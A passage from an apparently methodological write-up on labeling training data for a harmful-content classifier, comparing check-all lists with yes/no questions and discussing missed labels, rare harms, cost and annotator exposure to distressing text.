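A subsample corrects the label rate but leaves most of the missing labels uncorrected. In this example, the list missed about 200 privacy violations, and the subsample identified only 20 of them. The other 180 or so would remain in the training data, labeled as having no privacy violation. The project could still use the estimated error rates in the training-side corrections described earlier.

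The method works poorly for rare harms. If the subsample contained only two missed cases of a harm, the full set could plausibly contain anywhere from about 2 to 72. The project could improve the estimate by sampling more heavily from messages where omissions are more likely, such as those with another harm or a fairly high classifier score, and giving those messages less weight to compensate. It would still need to sample some of the remaining messages to find harms that both the annotators and the classifier missed.

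### When a check-all list is enough

A check-all list is a sensible choice if only a rough ranking of harms is needed, as long as the options are shuffled and the categories differ widely in frequency. A list can't reliably show whether a harm checked in 4% of messages is more common than one checked in 3.5%, because annotators may miss one of them more often.

A list may also be enough if the classifier only has to separate safe from unsafe messages, though the project should still check messages whose only harm is subtle.

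Rare harms need more care because losing 40 of 100 examples hurts a classifier more than losing 400 of 1,000. One option is to ask a yes/no question about every rare category, but with so few true cases, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false yeses than true ones. Experts should review every "yes" in these categories, which is feasible because the harms are rare.

Check-all labels are also poor data for studying which harms occur together, since the second label in a pair is often missing. They also cause problems for a service that sets a separate threshold for each category, because the same score means different things across categories if annotators missed one harm more often than another.

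Projects could mix formats across the taxonomy, keeping a list for obvious harms such as profanity and asking yes/no questions about three or four categories that a pilot shows annotators often miss. At 3 seconds per question, four questions would add 12 seconds per message, compared with 29 for the full yes/no format.

### Fatigue and distressing text

Yes/no questions could fail to recover missing labels if they exhaust annotators, since someone who has answered "no" a thousand times may stop considering the question. The tweet experiment is somewhat reassuring. Annotators applied each label less often in their second round through the same tweets, but still more often than the annotators using the list. However, they answered only two questions about each of up to 50 tweets, so the result is weak evidence of how annotators would handle 14 questions on thousands of messages.

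Designs also differ in how much distressing material annotators have to read. With all the yes/no questions on one screen, they read each message once, as they do with a list, but see it for almost twice as long. Splitting the work between three people triples the number of readings, so the 5,500 unsafe messages in the cost example would be read 16,500 times. More exposure could also make the labels worse, since some of the MTurk workers surveyed by Huang and colleagues said offensive content makes them answer untruthfully.

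The harm to workers is a reason to limit these designs even when they improve the data. In their 2026 course slides, Eckman and colleagues say that the psychological harm from violent and abusive material is well documented and that workers often lack mental health support. In this example, a yes/no subsample of 1,000 messages adds only 550 readings of unsafe text. A project could also limit the time each person spends on the worst categories and let people skip a message without losing pay. Without that option, an annotator who can't face another description of child abuse might mark it as safe to get past it.
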